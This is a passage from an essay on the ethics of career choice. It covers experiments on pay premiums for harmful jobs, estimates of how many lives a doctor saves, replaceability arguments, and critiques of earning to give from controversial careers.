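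Almost everyone, liar or truth-teller, wanted the honest job in every round. When the job was dishonest, the liars applied 90.6 per cent of the time and the truth-tellers 61.6 per cent. More than a fifth of the truth-tellers never applied for it. Honest advice paid roughly 3 francs a round, and dishonest advice paid about 2.6 francs more. The gap between the two groups' application rates widened over the rounds, even though the people who held back could see how much the others were earning.

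The two jobs required the same effort, so the difference in pay must have come from the difference in morality. The truth-tellers' motive for refusing is less clear. They may have wanted to reduce the harm, or to avoid causing it themselves. Refusing could protect children, because if too few people applied, some employers went without an adviser and their clients received no bad advice. Schultz argued that refusing can have a similar effect in real labour markets.

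### An experiment in which refusing helped nobody

A further experiment in 2023, with 354 participants, separated these motives. Each round had four jobs, which were always filled. If the human applicants asked for too much, a computer took the work.

In one set of markets, the worker had to choose a false statement that played down gun deaths among American children. The researchers later showed the statement to people in the United States. The worker also had to move money from a donation to Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies against gun regulation. She could move 0.60 francs, or give up 0.20 francs of her own earnings to move 0.40 instead. The computer always moved the full 0.60. In another set, the worker chose a true statement and moved money from the NRA to Everytown, and could pay 0.20 francs to move 0.60 instead of 0.40.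 In a third set, the job had no moral content.

A participant who cares only about how much harm is done should want the gun-lobby and gun-safety jobs equally. Refusing the gun-lobby job achieves nothing, since someone else will choose the same false statement and move at least as much money. If she takes the job, she can spend 0.20 francs to leave Everytown 0.20 better off and the NRA 0.20 worse off, a net improvement of 0.40. The gun-safety job offers her the same improvement at the same cost. She might even accept a low wage for the gun-lobby job to keep out someone who would do more damage. A participant who objects to taking part in the harm will avoid the gun-lobby job, even though avoiding it protects nobody.

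| | Gun-lobby job | Gun-safety job | Neutral job |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often truth-tellers applied | 79.4% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| How often liars applied | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| Average wage truth-tellers asked for | 1.98 francs | 0.81 francs | 1.28 francs |
| Average wage liars asked for | 1.13 francs | 0.76 francs | 1.13 francs |

The truth-tellers avoided the gun-lobby job or asked for more money to do it, but they didn't do this with the gun-safety job. The gun-lobby job paid about 0.55 francs more per round on average. One participant left a session and gave up the earnings, knowing that this would not change what either organisation received.

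George faces much the same choice, with far more at stake. The truth-tellers' behaviour suggests that reluctance like his is common and need not come from a mistake about the consequences. But it may not come from integrity either. The screen showed each worker's photograph beside a record of the jobs they had taken, so some people may have refused to avoid embarrassment. The researchers think this pressure was weak, because few participants would have known one another, but it could be strong in a real career. Someone might demand the same premium for a moral reason, such as not wanting to spread a falsehood, or for a non-moral one, such as not wanting friends to know about the job.

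The experiment also supports part of what the older chemist told George. Across the gun-lobby and gun-safety jobs, truth-tellers gave up money to get the better result 40 per cent of the time, and liars only 16 per cent. So when truth-tellers stayed out of the gun-lobby job, they tended to leave it to people less likely to limit the damage.

To the researchers' surprise, workers made this sacrifice 17.2 percentage points more often in the gun-lobby job than in the gun-safety job, even though the gun-lobby job had attracted more liars. The higher wage may have made the sacrifice easier to afford, since the difference fell to 9.9 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for pay. Workers may also have been trying to make amends for taking the job. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that everyone in a disreputable industry is indifferent to the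 harm it does.

### What people give up for useful work

If people want extra pay to do harm, they might also accept less pay to do good. There was little sign of this with the gun-safety job, which paid about the same as the neutral job, and the truth-tellers were no more eager for it than the liars were.

Surveys of the wider population find a modest effect. De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, described jobs to representative samples of working-age people in the Netherlands and Germany, varied how much each job benefited others, and asked for the lowest wage each person would accept. On average, people would give up 5.5 per cent of that wage in the Netherlands and 2.3 per cent in Germany for a job that benefited others more. On a wage of €20 an hour, that is €1.10 and 46 cents. The Germans would give up more, 9.8 per cent on average, for flexibility.

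These averages conceal wide disagreement. Fewer than half of the respondents would take any pay cut for a more useful job, and about a fifth wanted more money for it. De Schouwer and colleagues explain this by fairness. In their model, a worker's satisfaction with a job is

*w* + *θm* − *α*(*f* − *w*)² − *c*,

where *w* is again the wage and *c* the effort. Here *m* is the good the job does for others and *θ* is how much she values doing it, while *f* is the wage she considers fair and *α* is how much unfair pay bothers her. A more useful job raises *m*, which makes her willing to work for less. But it also raises *f*, because she thinks that someone who does so much good deserves better pay, and if the wage falls short of that she may ask for more. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the realisation that nurses and supermarket cashiers were essential led to widespread demands to pay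 them more.

The answers fit this explanation. Dutch respondents who cared less than most about fairness would give up 9.6 per cent of their wage for useful work, compared with 2.7 per cent among those who cared more. In Germany the figures were 6.1 and 1.2 per cent. Highly altruistic Germans would give up 9.7 per cent, while the less altruistic would want 4.7 per cent extra.

A person who wants more money for useful work may therefore still care about its usefulness. She may think that nurses should not have to subsidise everyone else's care. The average pay cut that people would accept for useful work is a poor measure of how much they value helping others, because it combines people who would accept less pay for such work with people who think it should pay more.

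The other evidence that De Schouwer and colleagues review is mixed. Nicole Maestas and colleagues (2023) found that American workers would give up only a small share of their pay for meaningful work, compared with what they would give up for control over their schedule or paid time off. Using Swedish administrative records, Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu found that people in sectors classed as sustainable earned 9 per cent less on average than people elsewhere. Like the Swiss premium, this gap may reflect differences between the jobs that the records do not show. Laura Leete used the 1990 US census and found no overall pay penalty for working in the non-profit sector after allowing for industry and occupation.

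The largest effect comes from online labour markets, where people bid for real work. Columbia Business School reported that in one of Vanessa Burbano's field experiments, workers who learned of an employer's social responsibility bid 44 per cent less. Someone can accept lower pay for a single online job even if she could not afford to do so every month for thirty years.

Comparing the Swiss premium of 7 to 15 per cent with the Dutch and German discounts cannot show whether people care more about avoiding harm than about doing good, because the Swiss figures describe wages in whole industries and the others describe answers about imaginary jobs. The gun experiment offers a fairer comparison, since the amounts of money at stake were the same for both campaigns. People demanded a premium for the harmful job but offered no discount for the helpful one. Under many moral theories, this pattern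 would be justified because the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them.

### How advertisers defend tobacco work

Some copywriters take the cigarette account, and they seldom say they have abandoned their principles. The sociologists Andrew Cohen and Shai Dromi interviewed dozens of advertising professionals for a paper published in 2018. The Week's *Is your job evil?* reports that many of them knew others considered their work morally dubious but insisted that it served their clients and society as a whole.

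One person who made advertisements for a tobacco company said that the client was fun to work with and wanted to do something cool. That is a good non-moral reason to enjoy the account, but it doesn't change what cigarettes do to smokers. An account planner, whose job is to work out what customers want, gave a better defence. The planner was against selling tobacco but thought that smokers had already made up their minds and "deserve advertising" to help them find the best or the cheapest product.

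The planner's defence is a moral argument, because it appeals to respect for other people's choices. Schultz makes a similar allowance for smokers who understand the risks. The defence has some merit if the advertisements only persuade committed smokers to change brands. But if they attract new smokers, or make it harder for existing ones to quit, the claim that nobody's mind will change is false, and the campaign has partly shaped the choice the planner wants to respect. Before accepting, a copywriter can learn a good deal about the likely effects by asking whom the client hopes to reach and how the agency will judge success.

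Interviews with people already in the business cannot establish whether they held these beliefs before they joined. They probably did differ somewhat from other people beforehand. Several days before the malaria experiment, Schneider and colleagues asked the participants how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. Those who later lied in the dice game had been more willing than the others to work for firms and industries with a bad reputation. But people may also adopt these beliefs once they need to defend their work. A copywriter who would have wanted an extra $15,000 in her first year may want nothing extra by her tenth, even though the cigarettes are just as dangerous.

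### What a copywriter can learn from her price

Evidence of this kind suggests that people don't treat ordinary jobs as morally indifferent. In the gun experiment, participants gave up money to avoid one job but not another, though both involved little more than selecting a sentence and swapping coloured Lego bricks that stood for donations. Most would still take the job they disliked if it paid enough. The truth-tellers applied for the gun-lobby job in nearly four rounds out of five, so they weighed the moral objection against the pay rather than treating it as a bar to taking the job.

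But the price someone would accept does not show that she has weighed these considerations correctly, because it depends on how much she needs the money as well as on how strongly she objects. Two copywriters might have the same opinion of cigarettes, and their advertisements would do equal harm, yet one with savings might want an extra $20,000 while one behind on the rent might settle for $2,000.

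Prices also reflect what people believe to be wrong. Only 11.6 per cent of the participants in the gun experiment thought it ethical to take money from Everytown for the NRA. A group of committed NRA members might have demanded a premium for the gun-safety job. Opera singers once earned more because of a prejudice against their profession. A harmful trade with a good reputation might pay no premium.

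The most serious limitation is that the person paid for a risk may not be the person who bears it. A roofer who accepts extra pay for dangerous work is the one who may fall, but when a copywriter accepts extra pay for a cigarette account, the risk of disease falls on smokers. Her reservation wage is the sum at which she no longer minds the work, and smokers have no part in setting it. Even if she needs the extra $10,000 to support a parent, she has to compare what the money does for her parent with what the advertisements do to smokers.

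She can still learn something from her price by asking what would change it. If she would accept much less if nobody would find out who her client was, she is mostly worried about her reputation. If secrecy wouldn't lower her price, and she would think it wrong for a stranger to accept less, her objection is probably moral. She should then examine it as she would any other moral claim, starting with whether the campaign will lead more people to smoke.

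## The doctor whose post someone else would have filled

Doctors seldom have to defend their choice of career to friends. Medicine is the standard example of a career that does good, and many people enter it for that reason. Gregory Lewis wrote in his application to a British medical school that he wanted to help others and could not resist the chance of a worthwhile career. He later tried to calculate how much good one more doctor does. *How many lives does a doctor save?* (Lewis, 2015) sets out his estimate, which first appeared in 2012 on the website of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that Benjamin Todd founded to help people do good through their work.

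### From medicine as a whole to one more doctor

British life expectancy rose from about 47 in 1900 to about 80. Medicine probably accounts for only a small part of this rise, because people also became richer, ate better, and lived and worked in cleaner, safer places. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, from a later version of the series, gives the example of tuberculosis. Deaths from it had fallen by about 80 per cent before doctors had an effective drug.

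To estimate medicine's share, Lewis relied on the researcher John Bunker, who took the benefits of common treatments from clinical trials and added them up across the population. Lewis converted Bunker's figures into years of healthy life:

1. Medicine adds about 5.25 years to the average life, and harm caused by treatment takes away about 0.75, so the net gain is 4.5 years.
2. Medicine also gives the average person five more years free of disability. Lewis counted these as 2.5 healthy years, making 7 in all.
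3. For 62.6 million people, that comes to about 438 million healthy years.
4. Shared among roughly 172,000 doctors, it is about 2,550 healthy years each over a career, or some 90 lives.

Lewis regarded this as an upper bound. Treatments work better in trials than in everyday practice, and he had given doctors all the credit for work they share with nurses, scientists, cleaners and managers.

A student who wants to know what she would add also needs a different figure, because existing doctors already do the health service's most urgent work. Lewis later wrote that there was no "Greg-shaped hole" when he left clinical practice. His colleagues took over the most important work he would have done and dropped the least important work they had planned. In the same way, one more doctor mostly adds low-priority work, such as treating minor injuries a little better. Economists call this diminishing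 marginal returns.

In 2012 Lewis estimated the effect of one extra doctor by three methods, all based on comparing countries, and got 950, 670 and 645 healthy years per career. He settled on 760, about 25 lives, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 600 to 920. That interval was much too narrow. When he adjusted for national income and health spending in his second method, he could not be confident that extra doctors lengthened lives at all.

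He cut the figures sharply in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, published in 2023. The average fell to about 2,100 healthy years, or 70 lives. For the extra doctor, he fitted a curve to data from around the world. If a country has *d* doctors per 100,000 people, those 100,000 people lose roughly this many healthy years annually to illness and early death:

25,060 + 500,000 / (8.96 + *d*).

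Lewis's footnote gives 50,000, but his results require 500,000. Britain has about 300 doctors per 100,000 people, so the loss is 26,678 healthy years. With 301 doctors, it would be 26,673. The extra doctor therefore saves five healthy years for each year she works, or 200 over a 40-year career, which is equivalent to saving about seven lives.

Even this is probably too high, because richer countries have more doctors and are also healthier for other reasons. When Lewis allowed for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the effect fell by half, to about three lives per career, and was not statistically significant. He suggested dividing the estimate by at least two because other staff share the work, and by at least two again because medical schools have a fixed number of places, so someone else would have taken the doctor's place. His final guess was about one healthy year of life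 for each year of work.

| | 2012 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 2,550 healthy years (90 lives) | 2,100 healthy years (70 lives) |
| One extra doctor, before further adjustments | 760 (25 lives) | 200 (7 lives) |
| A person deciding to become a doctor | 600 (20 lives) | about 40 (1 or 2 lives) |

Lewis has good reason to think that an extra doctor does much less good than the average one, but his last figure is little more than an informed guess. There are only about 200 countries to compare, and those with more doctors also tend to have more money, schools and clean water, so it is hard to isolate the doctors' effect. In the time between the two versions, 80,000 Hours used a figure of about five lives, and thought that a doctor in a rich country may well do more good than she would in many other jobs. Saving even one life is a weighty moral reason, so the decision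 to study medicine matters morally on any of these estimates.

### Ten lives a week against nine

Lewis's final adjustment depends on who would take the student's place. The simplest way to account for the replacement is to subtract their output from the student's. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. If she would save ten lives a week and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the job would save one additional life a week.

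Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the Simple Analysis and objected that it leaves out most of the replacements. The next applicant would usually have had another job. When he takes Sophie's post, someone else takes that job and leaves another in turn.

Suppose Tom is next in line for the charity post. Uma would then take Tom's job at a hospital, and Victor, who works outside medicine, would take Uma's job at a clinic. If Sophie turns the charity down, she will do office work that saves nobody. The lives saved each week are as follows:

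| Post | If Sophie joins the charity | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Sophie, 10 | Tom, 9 |
| Hospital | Tom, 4 | Uma, 3 |
| Clinic | Uma, 2 | Victor, 1 |
| Total | 16 | 13 |

Sophie therefore makes a difference of three lives a week. The Simple Analysis misses two of them because it compares only the people who might work for the charity.

The chain can also reduce Sophie's effect. If Uma is better suited to the hospital than Tom and would save six lives there instead of three, the second total rises to 16 and Sophie makes no difference. If instead Uma would save three but nobody would replace her at the clinic, the second total falls to 12 and Sophie's difference rises to four.

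Todd proposed a Sophisticated Analysis that counts every step, and argued that a job's consequences, counted this way, typically settle which career is ethically preferable. But Sophie is unlikely to know who would fill a vacancy at a clinic she has never heard of. She can simplify the problem if the posts are much alike and each person would do equally well in any of them. Tom and Uma then save the same number of lives whatever Sophie decides, and the difference she makes is the number of lives she would save minus the number Victor would save. So she should compare herself with the person who only just gets into the profession. That person may be much weaker than the runner-up for her own post.

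### When an extra applicant creates a post

The number of posts can change too. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) applies the ordinary theory of supply and demand. When one more person is willing to do a job, wages fall very slightly, employers hire slightly more people, and some other workers leave for different fields. Let *D* be the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly employers respond to a change in wages, and *S* the elasticity of supply, meaning how strongly workers respond. On average, the newcomer adds

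*D* / (*D* + *S*)

posts. No hospital will notice one more applicant, but if a thousand of them would lead hospitals to create 400 posts, each applicant adds 0.4 of a post on average.

In his section of the 2012 doctor estimate, on replacement, Todd put this fraction at 0.6, but the elasticities he assumed, 0.5 for demand and 0.75 for supply, give 0.4. The error matters less than it might seem because he also assumed that a newcomer displaces weaker doctors, who do about 55 per cent as much good as an average one. On his figures, an average newcomer adds 1 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.78 of a doctor, which roughly accounts for the reduction from 760 healthy years to 600. With the corrected fraction, she adds 1 − 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.67 of a doctor, or about 510 healthy years, and the estimate falls from 20 lives to 17.

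The limit on medical school places matters more. If the number of places is fixed, an extra applicant adds no doctors, though she may allow the school to choose slightly better students. Once she has qualified, her leaving could reduce the number of doctors, because hospitals have more freedom over pay and how many doctors they hire. She may therefore be almost completely replaceable as an applicant at 17 but much less so as a doctor at 27.

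The 2014 article tentatively suggests that each person who enters charity work adds between half a post and a whole one, because people who want such work don't readily leave it when pay falls. If so, MacAskill's assumption that someone else would do the same job understates the good Sophie would do at the charity.

### Why 80,000 Hours apologised

In 2015 Todd published a correction, 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He had seen people use the argument to dismiss both the good they would do at an effective charity and the harm they would do in a dubious job, much as George's older colleague did. Todd replied that replaceability shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, and that it can still be large.

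He thought the effect was often much more than nothing. An employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be far better than the second best. Even a modest chance that a post will stay empty changes the result a lot. If there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody would replace Sophie, her expected difference is 10 − 0.7 × 9 = 3.7 lives a week instead of one, leaving aside the rest of the chain.

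Todd admitted 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that the direct effect of taking a job was typically near zero. He feared this had discouraged people from joining good organisations, including his own, and he apologised. He now advised applicants to ask employers what they would do if they couldn't hire them, and added that someone who suits a post unusually well is probably hard to replace. He still allowed that the argument could hold, but wrote that to be confident a job does little good, one needs the kind of detailed analysis that 80,000 Hours had done for doctors.

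### Should a competent doctor retire?

Todd assumed that a doctor is usually better than her replacement would be, because the employer chose her. The philosopher Saul Smilansky considered people who are worse than their replacements would be. Futility Closet's *Stepping Down* (2010) quotes his argument from *Ten Moral Paradoxes* (2007). He argues that in some professions many people are waiting for a post, half of those who have one are below average, and leaving would not cause them enormous hardship. He concludes that the best thing a great many people could do professionally is leave their profession.

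A 58-year-old doctor might be good at her job and recognise 88 of every 100 serious illnesses she sees. If her replacement would recognise 92, four more of every 100 seriously ill patients would be diagnosed correctly if she left. Smilansky treats this as a problem of integrity. If she became a doctor for her patients' sake, it is awkward to keep a post in which someone else would serve them better. Williams used integrity to defend George's loyalty to his deepest commitment, whereas Smilansky uses it to ask whether such loyalty might require giving up the job.

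His premises do not show that half of all doctors should leave their posts. A doctor who is worse than her average colleague may still be better than the applicants waiting for a post, who may lack experience and whom hospitals may have rejected for good reasons. But a doctor who was the best candidate at 30 might not be at 58, and she does not have to compete for her post again every year.

*Must I Retire Now?* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, offers another objection. If hospitals give the hardest cases to the best doctors, a brilliant newcomer will take difficult work, everyone below will move down slightly, and the retiring doctor's patients will get someone only marginally better. Todd's chain shows why this reply is inadequate: patients at each step get a slightly better doctor, and the small improvements add up. The blog post's stronger objection is that the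 number of jobs may not be fixed. In a flexible market, a talented newcomer doesn't have to wait for anyone to retire. Smilansky's argument therefore works best where jobs are limited, pay is rigid and many able people are waiting. The blog post's suggested example is the Supreme Court.

James Lenman rejected the argument in a 2007 paper, "Why I Have No Plans to Retire", which he subtitled a defence of "moderate professional complacency". A moderately complacent doctor asks whether she does her work well, and does not think she is failing merely because someone else could do it better. Lang (2014), in *Jobs, Institutions, and Beneficial Retirement*, adds that such jobs exist both to achieve a profession's goals and to give people careers in which they can find security and fulfilment. Few people would spend ten years training for a post that they had to surrender as soon as a better candidate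 appeared, and patients would suffer if fewer people trained.

This is a good reason to deny that the doctor must retire, but she may still have a moral reason to retire. Smilansky also argued that people who can retire comfortably would lose much less by leaving than the unemployed lose by waiting. Philosophy, et cetera's *Beneficent Retirement and Academic Successorships* (2020) suggests that a similar conclusion may hold even for academics who are better than average. A doctor of 64 with a full pension and an able successor might do more than duty requires by leaving early. A doctor of 40 with a mortgage would probably lose more by leaving than her patients would gain.

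### Credit for work that someone else would have done

In *Docs Not So Helpful*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson recalls writing in 2006 that doctors "cannot take full credit" for the value of what they do. In *Replaceability*, the blogger jefftk imagines a surgeon who would perform 4,000 life-saving operations if she worked until 70, but who retires at 47 after performing 2,000. Other surgeons save the remaining 2,000 patients. They would presumably have saved many of the first 2,000 too if she had never gone to medical school, which raises the question of what those patients owe her.

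Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, argues that being replaceable takes something away from a worker's life. He defines a contribution as an achievement that makes the world better than it would otherwise have been, and thinks contributions are especially important to how well a life goes. In his example, the gods let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top of the hill, where it will form part of a temple, but they also summon Heracles, who could easily push it up. If Sisyphus pushes it up anyway, he makes no contribution in this sense, because Heracles would have done it.

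Sisyphus might try sending Heracles away so that nobody else could do the work. Dietz thinks this would be futile, because the boulder would still have reached the top if Sisyphus had neither sent Heracles away nor pushed it himself. For the same reason, a doctor can't make her career more valuable by discouraging other applicants.

Dietz mainly discusses what makes a life good for the person who lives it, which is different from whether that person deserves credit. He allows that someone who helps a nephew with his homework might take credit, even if the boy would have managed just as easily alone. The surgeon's claim is stronger, since she performed the operations and her possible replacements did not. Andrew Fastow accepted that Enron could have found another finance chief and that this did not excuse him. It would be odd if replaceable people could deserve blame for what they do but not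 credit.

It would also be a mistake to give each doctor credit only for her marginal difference. On Lewis's 2023 figures, before the later adjustments, a thousand average doctors save 70,000 lives, but adding one more doctor saves only seven. If each of the thousand got credit for seven, nobody would get credit for the other 63,000. Dietz accepts that people can make a valuable contribution together even when one member of the group makes no difference alone. He also cites Julia Nefsky's argument that a person can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

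A student deciding whether to train should still use the marginal figure, because her decision affects only one doctor's work. But she shouldn't treat the figure as permanent. Lewis points out that if everyone who wanted to be a doctor in Britain chose another career, an additional doctor could eventually do much more good.

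## The graduate who takes a lucrative job in order to give

Sophie, the graduate who could save lives as a charity doctor in the developing world, has another job offer. The charity would pay her an average of $50,000 a year over her career. The other job would pay about $150,000, and she would give two thirds of it to the best charities she knows of, leaving her the same $50,000. MacAskill argues that she would do far more good by taking the better-paid job and giving.

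Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The idea is older than the phrase. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* cites John Wesley, the eighteenth-century founder of Methodism, who preached "Gain all you can, save all you can, give all you can." Wesley added that people should not hurt themselves or their neighbours in the process.

The article's modern example is Jeff Kaufman, the blogger who imagined the surgeon retiring at 47. As a software engineer at Google, he earned about $250,000 a year and gave away half, nearly enough to pay two non-profit chief executives $65,000 each. In 2022 he said that he and his wife, Julia Wise, had donated about $2 million over 13 years. About half went to charities recommended by GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar. At roughly $5,000 per life, that half saved about 200 lives. Lewis's final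 guess was that a British student who decides to become a doctor saves one or two lives over a whole career. Both figures are uncertain, but even if either were badly wrong, the donations would still have saved more lives.

### Why a giver might do more than a charity worker

MacAskill's main conclusion, which he calls the Weak Claim, is that giving from a higher-paid but "morally innocuous" career is typically ethically preferable to working for a charity. He counts a career as innocuous if there is no strong moral reason against it apart from its consequences. His examples include engineering, pharmacy, flying aircraft, private medicine and actuarial work. He ranks careers here only by altruistic reasons, so the claim does not imply that Sophie must take the better-paid job.

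He is arguing against careers guides that recommend charity work because it "makes a difference". He accepts that test and thinks charity work often fails it, for these reasons:

- **Pay.** Sophie's $100,000 a year would pay for someone to do the charity job and for another worker as well.
- **Fungible money.** Money can support almost any cause, while a worker can only help the organisation that hires her. MacAskill cites a finding that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. If Sophie could only get a job at a median charity, even a donation of half her charity salary to the best programme would do many times more.
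- **Uncertainty about causes.** Over 30 years, Sophie will probably change her mind about which problem matters most. A donor can switch from malaria to climate change within a day, but a tropical doctor cannot easily become an expert on green technology.
- **Replaceability.** Another applicant would do much of the charity work without her, but whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give little away.

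Uncertainty also gives the graduate some reason to work directly for a cause. A doctor who works in a clinic for ten years learns which programmes fail, while a donor has to rely on someone else for this knowledge. Skills can also transfer between causes. 80,000 Hours points out that a good manager at a pandemic charity could probably manage a climate charity too.

### Where the factor of forty comes from

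MacAskill estimates that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by giving. Let *w* be the number of charity workers her donations pay for, *e* the number of times more effective their charity is than the one she would have joined, and *r* the share of the benefit from her charity job that would have happened without her. Then

difference made by giving ÷ difference made by working = *we* / (1 − *r*).

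He assumes that she could fund two workers, that their charity is ten times as effective, and that half of the benefit would have happened anyway. This gives 2 × 10 / 0.5 = 40. He calls these figures conservative, and the last one is, since in his own example of ten lives against nine, *r* is 0.9 and the ratio is 200.

Other assumptions that are just as reasonable reduce it:

| Assumption changed | *w* | *e* | *r* | Ratio |
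|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MacAskill's estimate) | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 40 |
| A charity worker costs twice her salary, counting drugs, transport and management | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Nobody would have done Sophie's charity work | 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Sophie stops giving after 10 years of a 40-year career | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Sophie's own charity is as effective as those she would fund | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
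| All of these changes | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

With all the changes together, Sophie would do four times as much good by joining the charity. (The formula is slightly unfair to giving when nobody would replace her, because the charity would then save her salary and could spend it on something else.)

The effectiveness of the charities matters most. MacAskill's factor of ten comes from comparing someone who chooses carefully where to give with someone who works for an ordinary charity. But if Sophie knows enough to pick the best charities as a donor, she can also apply to work for them. MacAskill replies that she is unlikely to get a job at the very best one, whereas it will nearly always take her money. That is a fair point about most applicants, but not about someone who already has an offer from an excellent charity.

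MacAskill's figure for replacement is also open to doubt. 80,000 Hours later suggested that each newcomer to charity work adds at least half a post. If that is right and the workers are equally good, *r* lies between 0 and 0.5, and MacAskill's figure is at the top of that range.

The formula also assumes that the people Sophie pays for would be as good at the work as she is. To check this, 80,000 Hours suggests asking the charity. Someone who could give $30,000 a year can ask whether it would rather have the money or have her on its staff. The answer reflects her ability and how hard it is to recruit, though a new graduate may not yet know how good she will be at either job. The better choice can also change over a career. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to help develop a system that monitors wastewater for signs of new pandemics, and he and Wise now expect to do most of their good through their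 work.

### Giving from a controversial job

MacAskill's Strong Claim goes further, holding that it is often ethically preferable to give from a better-paid but morally controversial career than from a less well-paid innocuous one. A career is controversial if there is typically a strong moral reason against it, whatever its consequences. Examples include working for an oil or arms company and some kinds of financial speculation. He excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing and child trafficking.

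The Strong Claim depends on controversial jobs paying more. With a premium of 15 per cent, about the highest estimate in the Swiss study of disreputable industries, Sophie could give an extra $22,500 a year, enough to save four or five lives at Kaufman's figure for the cost of saving a life. Only this extra money can help to justify a harmful job, because she could have given the first $100,000 from an innocuous one.

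Killing one patient to give her organs to five others is wrong, even though it saves more lives. If pursuing a controversial career were wrong in the same way, Sophie's donations could not justify it. MacAskill describes two conditions under which he thinks such a career is different.

One consideration is that nobody ends up worse off. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would have taken the job and caused at least as much carbon dioxide to be released, so her decision harms nobody and helps the people who receive her donations. MacAskill compares her with Jim, because the villager Jim shoots would have died anyway.

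But Jim knows what the captain will do, while Sophie has to guess how the labour market will respond to her choice. One more person willing to work as an engineer adds a fraction of a post, as does one more person willing to work for a charity. She may also be better at the job than the runner-up, in which case she may well help to produce more petrochemicals. MacAskill suggests that she could use her position to reduce emissions. Perhaps she could, but if this cost the company money, she might miss the promotions that make the job worth taking.

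The other condition is that she does not intend the harm. MacAskill imagines a trader whose speculation makes wheat prices less stable and so hurts poor people. If she does less damage than her replacement would, he compares her with someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much damage or more, he compares her with a bomber who destroys an ammunition factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die. In that case the good she does must be much greater than the harm, so saving 101 people would not justify killing 100.

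In both comparisons, the harmful act also does the good. Diverting the train saves the five, and destroying the factory shortens the war. The trader's speculation, by contrast, only produces a salary. The good depends on a separate decision to give the money away, which she has to make again every year and can reverse at any time. The harm is also not always clearly a side effect. If she profits because hungry people have to pay more for bread, their loss is close to being the source of the donation.

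### Schindler and Engels

MacAskill's strongest evidence is our admiration for two real people, one of whom is Oskar Schindler. Schindler ran factories that supplied the German army, first with mess kits and later with ammunition, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to controversial careers because they cause harm has to explain why Schindler acted well.

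Schindler's case refutes the simple view that working within an evil enterprise is always wrong, but he differs from a wheat trader in important ways. He saved his own workers, who were victims of the regime he supplied, partly by employing them. The trader hurts some poor people and helps others, who may live on a different continent. Schindler also reduced the harm he did by running his factory badly, and could still protect his workers, while a trader who avoids the most damaging trades may earn a smaller bonus and have less to give. Finally, Schindler had few other ways to save anyone in the middle of a genocide, whereas Sophie could become a pharmacist.

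MacAskill's example of integrity is Friedrich Engels, a communist who worked for years in his family's textile business, a job he hated, and used his pay to support Karl Marx's research and writing. MacAskill thinks this took more integrity than refusing the job would have.

He uses the case to limit what follows from George's refusal to make chemical weapons. He argues that reasons of integrity do not apply to people who have no deep commitment against the work, including many graduates choosing a first career, or to people whose commitment is based on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because people who work there usually make climate change worse. If she could do more to prevent climate change by taking the job and funding campaigns, her deeper commitment supports taking it.

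This works for commitments to an outcome. Engels wanted to end capitalism, and he could pursue that aim from inside a cotton firm. But some people are committed to not doing a certain thing themselves. This may be true of George and of the honest participants who avoided the gun-lobby job in the experiment on gun campaigns. Engels could also have been true to his deepest convictions while his firm treated its workers unfairly.

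### Can donations repair the harm?

*If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 post on a University of Oxford ethics blog, criticizes the case for earning to give in finance. It points out that a banker can easily count the lives her donations save but can hardly estimate the harm her work does. She also feels wholly responsible for the good, while she shares responsibility for the harm with thousands of colleagues. She may therefore believe she is doing more good than harm when she is not. The post quotes Brooke Allen, who worked on Wall Street for more than three decades, as saying that everyone involved in turning mortgages into securities would have to give "more than they have ever made" to undo the harm they caused.

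Allen's answer is an impression of a whole industry, without figures. Dividing the damage of the 2008 financial crisis among all bankers would repeat the mistake of crediting each new doctor with an equal share of the benefits of medicine. Sophie needs to know how much harm one more banker adds, which might be far less than the average or, in a badly supervised trading team, far more. People sometimes disagree even about whether an activity is harmful. A reader of the post replied that economists since Adam Smith have argued that speculation in food does not cause hunger. On this view, speculators even out supplies by buying grain when it is plentiful and selling it when it is scarce. But the warning about bias is sound, because anyone who wants the job has a motive to leave the harm out of the calculation.

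The post also argues that replaceability could justify any job. A drug dealer can say that someone else would sell the drugs if he didn't, and that he gives more to his village than a rival would. The Colombian trafficker Pablo Escobar, for example, built houses, schools and health centres. MacAskill objects to reprehensible careers on practical grounds, because morally sensitive people could not bring themselves to pursue them and because pursuing them would discredit the idea of giving. The post answers that people who think of themselves as good often do terrible things, and that bankers have a bad reputation too.

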